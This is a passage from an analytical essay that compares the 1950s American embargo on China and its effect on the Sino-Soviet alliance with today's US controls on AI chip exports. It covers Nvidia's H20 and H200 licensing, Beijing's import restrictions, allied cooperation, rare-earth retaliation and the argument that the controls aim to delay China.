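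Even without the controls, China would certainly have asked Moscow for a lot. Amy King, another reviewer in the roundtable that Xia introduced, argues that Beijing's foreign economic policy was partly an "economic imperative" and not just the deliberate strategy that Zhang describes. China was poor and needed credit to build heavy industry, and it's hard to imagine Western governments lending it billions in the 1950s. It would also have gone to Moscow for weapons. But it could have bought more capital goods elsewhere without the cost of the controls, so Zhou would have had less to ask for, even if he had still needed to make the trip.

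The Soviet response is harder to guess. The limits on Soviet industry that Stalin cited in 1952 would have been the same whatever the Americans sold to China. With other suppliers available, China might have bargained better with Moscow, but it might also have lost patience with Moscow sooner. Soviet records could help settle this, so Warren Cohen's complaint that Zhang used his Soviet sources less strikingly than his Chinese ones matters most here.

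In 1957 the allies dropped their extra restrictions, which provided a rough test of the alternative. The CIA's analysts had expected more trade with the West to reduce the friction between Beijing and Moscow, but the friction got worse. This is only weak evidence against Zhang, because China had few spare exports to pay for Western goods and had by then already run up the debts that officials such as Long Yun resented.

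Without the embargo, the Sino-Soviet alliance would probably still have broken down over ideology and leadership, perhaps a few years later and with less bitterness about money. The quarrel over aid may have contributed to the collapse, as Zhang claims, but the embargo was probably not the main reason for it.

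## Are AI chip controls having the effects that Zhang described?

The chip controls are having only some of the effects that Zhang described. They have given China another reason to make its own chips, much as the embargo encouraged self-reliance in the 1950s. But no ally of China's can supply better chips than the Americans, so the controls haven't made China dependent on an ally, and a quarrel over aid like the one Zhang described can't easily follow. China can also retaliate now in ways that it couldn't in the 1950s.

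### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Biden administration described its policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning it would block a few technologies with military uses and leave other trade alone. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, responded by selling China weaker versions that the rules allowed. The department tightened the rules in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them.

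President Trump's second administration has changed its chip controls several times. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The licensing rule that followed in January 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), capped shipments of a chip to China at half of those to American customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States also put a 25 percent tariff on the chips passing through the country on their way to China, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

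Few of the chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was also holding the chips back. When it admitted the first deliveries in August, it made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval. That month Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October.

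Meanwhile, the US government was closing gaps in the rules. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licenses too, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. Chinese companies had also been renting American chips remotely in other countries' data centers, which the earlier controls didn't prevent. On November 16 BIS issued a rule against this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that data centers must now identify the users they serve from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries. The rule also tightened licensing for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

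Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later but did not resolve the dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were still getting its chips into China, the subject of Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026). As of early December 2026, the United States still bans exports of the most advanced chips to China, Nvidia has licenses for the H200 but isn't shipping it, and Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips.

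### Who draws the comparison

Gray cites Zhang's book for its account of how China had few alternatives to the Soviet Union, which gave less than it promised. But his warning for the present is mostly about allies. He argues that American leverage over China used to rest on allies' trust in American protection and on China's economic weakness, and that both have declined. He mentions AI only in passing, as one of the supply chains for which Washington is now trying to build coalitions.

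The China Project's 2023 essay *The next world war will be economic* doesn't mention Zhang, and makes the more familiar argument that American sanctions pushed China's leaders into an "uncomfortable and short-lived dalliance" with the Soviet Union. It counts this among the reasons to think that sanctions on China fail. The essay notes that the alliance was short-lived but doesn't address whether the sanctions helped to end it, which was their whole purpose for Dulles. It is also mainly about financial sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan, which would be far broader than the chip controls.

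*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) offers the most detailed comparison, drawing mainly on CoCom's controls on the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno argue that control lists tend to grow, that the target gets much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement sets allies against each other. They expect all three problems to be worse with China. The chip controls have grown, since they began with chips and chipmaking machines and now also cover foreign subsidiaries and rented computing. But the H20 and H200 decisions loosened the controls, so the expansion has been erratic.

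Large differences between the two cases complicate all these comparisons. The American embargo banned all trade with China, while the chip controls cover a list of advanced goods. The China Project put American exports to China at $153.8 billion a year and imports at $536.8 billion, well after Washington had begun restricting sales to Chinese technology companies. At the time of the embargo, China was a poor farming country that needed foreign machinery for almost any kind of industry, and it is now the world's largest manufacturer. The allied controls of 1951 and 1952 came during a war in which several of the allies were fighting Chinese troops, and nothing comparable unites the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines today.

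### Ties with Russia

In 1952 Stalin could tell Zhou Enlai that China had only one source for what it wanted, but Russia could not say the same about AI chips today, because it makes only older types of chip. Since Western governments cut off its supplies over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia has bought much of its electronics from or through China. It is now the weaker partner and depends on China for technology more than China depends on it.

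China and Russia have grown closer, but the timing makes it hard to attribute this to the chip controls. They declared a friendship with "no limits" in February 2022, eight months before the controls began. Mao's decision to lean towards Moscow likewise came before the embargo. The war in Ukraine and both countries' hostility to American alliances better explain their closeness since 2022.

American policy does give China and Russia a common grievance, since the November rule covers customers from both. Russia can also be useful to China without making chips. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the loose successor to CoCom, and Lind and Mastanduno say it has obstructed updates to the group's control lists. It probably does this for its own reasons, but China may benefit. None of this is the dependence that Zhang described. Relations among the three powers are also more fluid than in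 the 1950s. Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way talks in Shenzhen on November 19, which Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described as a possible turning point or just a photo opportunity.

After 2022, Chinese companies did find an outside supplier in foreign data centers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) includes an analyst's estimate that these provide roughly 30 percent of the companies' AI computing power. But the data centers run on American chips, so renting from them left China dependent on the country whose controls it was trying to get around. Washington could then restrict the rentals too.

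The chip shortage inside China is a closer parallel to the quarrel over Soviet aid. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Kok and colleagues quote an investment analyst who expects a fierce fight over the supply, with start-ups such as Moonshot AI having to rent computing power from their larger rivals. As with Soviet aid, the customers want more than the supplier can make, but here both are Chinese and Beijing can decide who gets the chips.

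### Self-reliance in chips

The controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking by sending customers to Chinese suppliers. A Chinese company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to accept a worse chip from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips. The controls took away much of that choice, which gave Huawei buyers, income and practical experience. Kok and colleagues write that the November rule is likely to turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told them that China had learned it couldn't depend on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

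Huawei's history supports this. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American chips, and commentators called it crippled. Lind and Mastanduno write that it came back arguably stronger, with more of its own technology and a wider range of products, including an operating system that competes with Google's and Apple's.

The reply is that China would be doing this anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The plan came seven years before the chip controls, and also before Washington's campaign against Huawei. Beijing's response to the H200 is some evidence too. If the controls were the main reason for the policy, Beijing should have relaxed it when Washington offered this better chip, but it kept most H200s out. AsiaOne's report on Nvidia's halt attributes this to Beijing's wish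 to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by 2026 Beijing had seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within three months. A government that expects another ban has good reason to protect its own chipmakers while it can still buy foreign chips. China's refusal of the H200 could be partly an effect of the earlier controls. Most likely, China was always going to build a chip industry, and the controls made the effort more urgent and Chinese companies more willing to cooperate. Zhang and Niu Jun disagree in much the same way about Mao's turn to self-reliance in 1956.

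More effort doesn't necessarily produce more chips, especially since the controls also deny China the machines to make them. Home-grown chips still lag behind American ones, as Kok and colleagues report, and SMIC has almost no spare capacity to make more. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told them that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether.

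DeepSeek's experience is more encouraging for Beijing. Huawei's cloud service has run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips since early 2025, which shows that the chips are good enough to run a finished model for customers. Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. DeepSeek is also one of the buyers waiting for more chips.

The market figures need careful reading for the same reason as China's trade figures in the 1950s. The Hutong analyst puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55 percent in 2025, while James says Chinese chips had taken over by August 2026. They may both be right. But the Chinese share would rise even if Huawei made no more chips than before, because fewer of Nvidia's were coming in. The total computing power they can get matters most to Chinese AI companies, and they are short of it.

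### Allies and third countries

In the 1950s, many industrial countries could sell China a lathe or a generator. Today only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron dominate several other steps in chipmaking. Washington therefore needs help from fewer allies than it did then, but it badly needs the Netherlands and Japan.

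The Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict some of their exports, but they have been reluctant to go as far as the United States wants. Lind and Mastanduno report that the second Trump administration negotiated with them to stop their engineers from servicing machines already in China. According to Tang, senators were still proposing in November 2026 to compel both countries to match American restrictions, which suggests that the two governments had not agreed to everything. In the 1950s, the United States threatened to withhold aid from uncooperative allies. It can now threaten to apply its own rules to foreign companies, but Lind and Mastanduno warn that doing so caused political crises in American alliances during the Cold War.

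The H200 decision made the American request harder to defend. A Dutch or Japanese minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia was getting licenses to sell to them. In the 1950s, by contrast, Washington kept the strictest controls of any country.

Even so, the allied controls haven't collapsed. The China differential lasted about five years before Britain dropped it, and the chip controls are only four years old. Lind and Mastanduno predict that the coalition will weaken with time, which is plausible but hasn't been tested much yet.

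The leaks so far have mostly involved countries outside the coalition. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether anyone re-exported them. Malaysia's trade ministry told reporters that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". But the Malaysian investigation is about whether the exports broke Malaysian law, and Malaysia has never joined a body like CoCom.

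### China's power to retaliate

In 1950 China could do little in response to the embargo except seize American assets, because it sold nothing essential to the United States. China now mines most of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. These metals go into the magnets in cars, missiles and many kinds of machinery, and replacing the Chinese supply would take years.

China used rare earths as leverage in the autumn of 2025. On September 29 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Ten days later China announced broad export controls on rare earths. In the trade deal of November 1 the two sides agreed to suspend both measures. According to International Trade Insights (2025), the American suspension runs until November 9, 2026. The deal also covered tariffs and other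 matters, so rare earths may not have been the only reason for the American concession. But China got the United States to suspend an export control within weeks, which it never managed in the 1950s.

The threat remains. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths, although the earlier trade arrangement had been extended. Fear of a Chinese reaction may also affect how Washington enforces its existing controls. Tang reports that when the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access that followed, but BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security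 Council with writing it.

### Delay as the aim

Defenders of the chip controls can accept most of this, because they only need the controls to slow China down, not to stop it for good or divide it from Russia. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the differential in 1957 on similar grounds. The recent evidence that the controls are slowing China is fairly good. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centers. Even the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites an American report that the gap between the two countries' leading models could widen through 2027.

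Delay had some value against the Soviet Union too. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In AI, where a model can fall behind within months, even a two-year lead would be very large.

They object that a country can trail in technology and still be dangerous, as the Soviet Union was for decades. They also think the Soviets fell behind mainly because their economy made poor use of the technology they obtained. Chinese companies make good use of theirs, so the same controls should delay them less. The CIA found that even the Soviets had caught up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

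It is also hard to tell how much of the present delay Washington has caused. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips abroad by the end of 2026. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, each at least as powerful as an H100, would replace more than half of that. Beijing could relieve much of the shortage by letting them in, but so far it has preferred to wait for Chinese chips.
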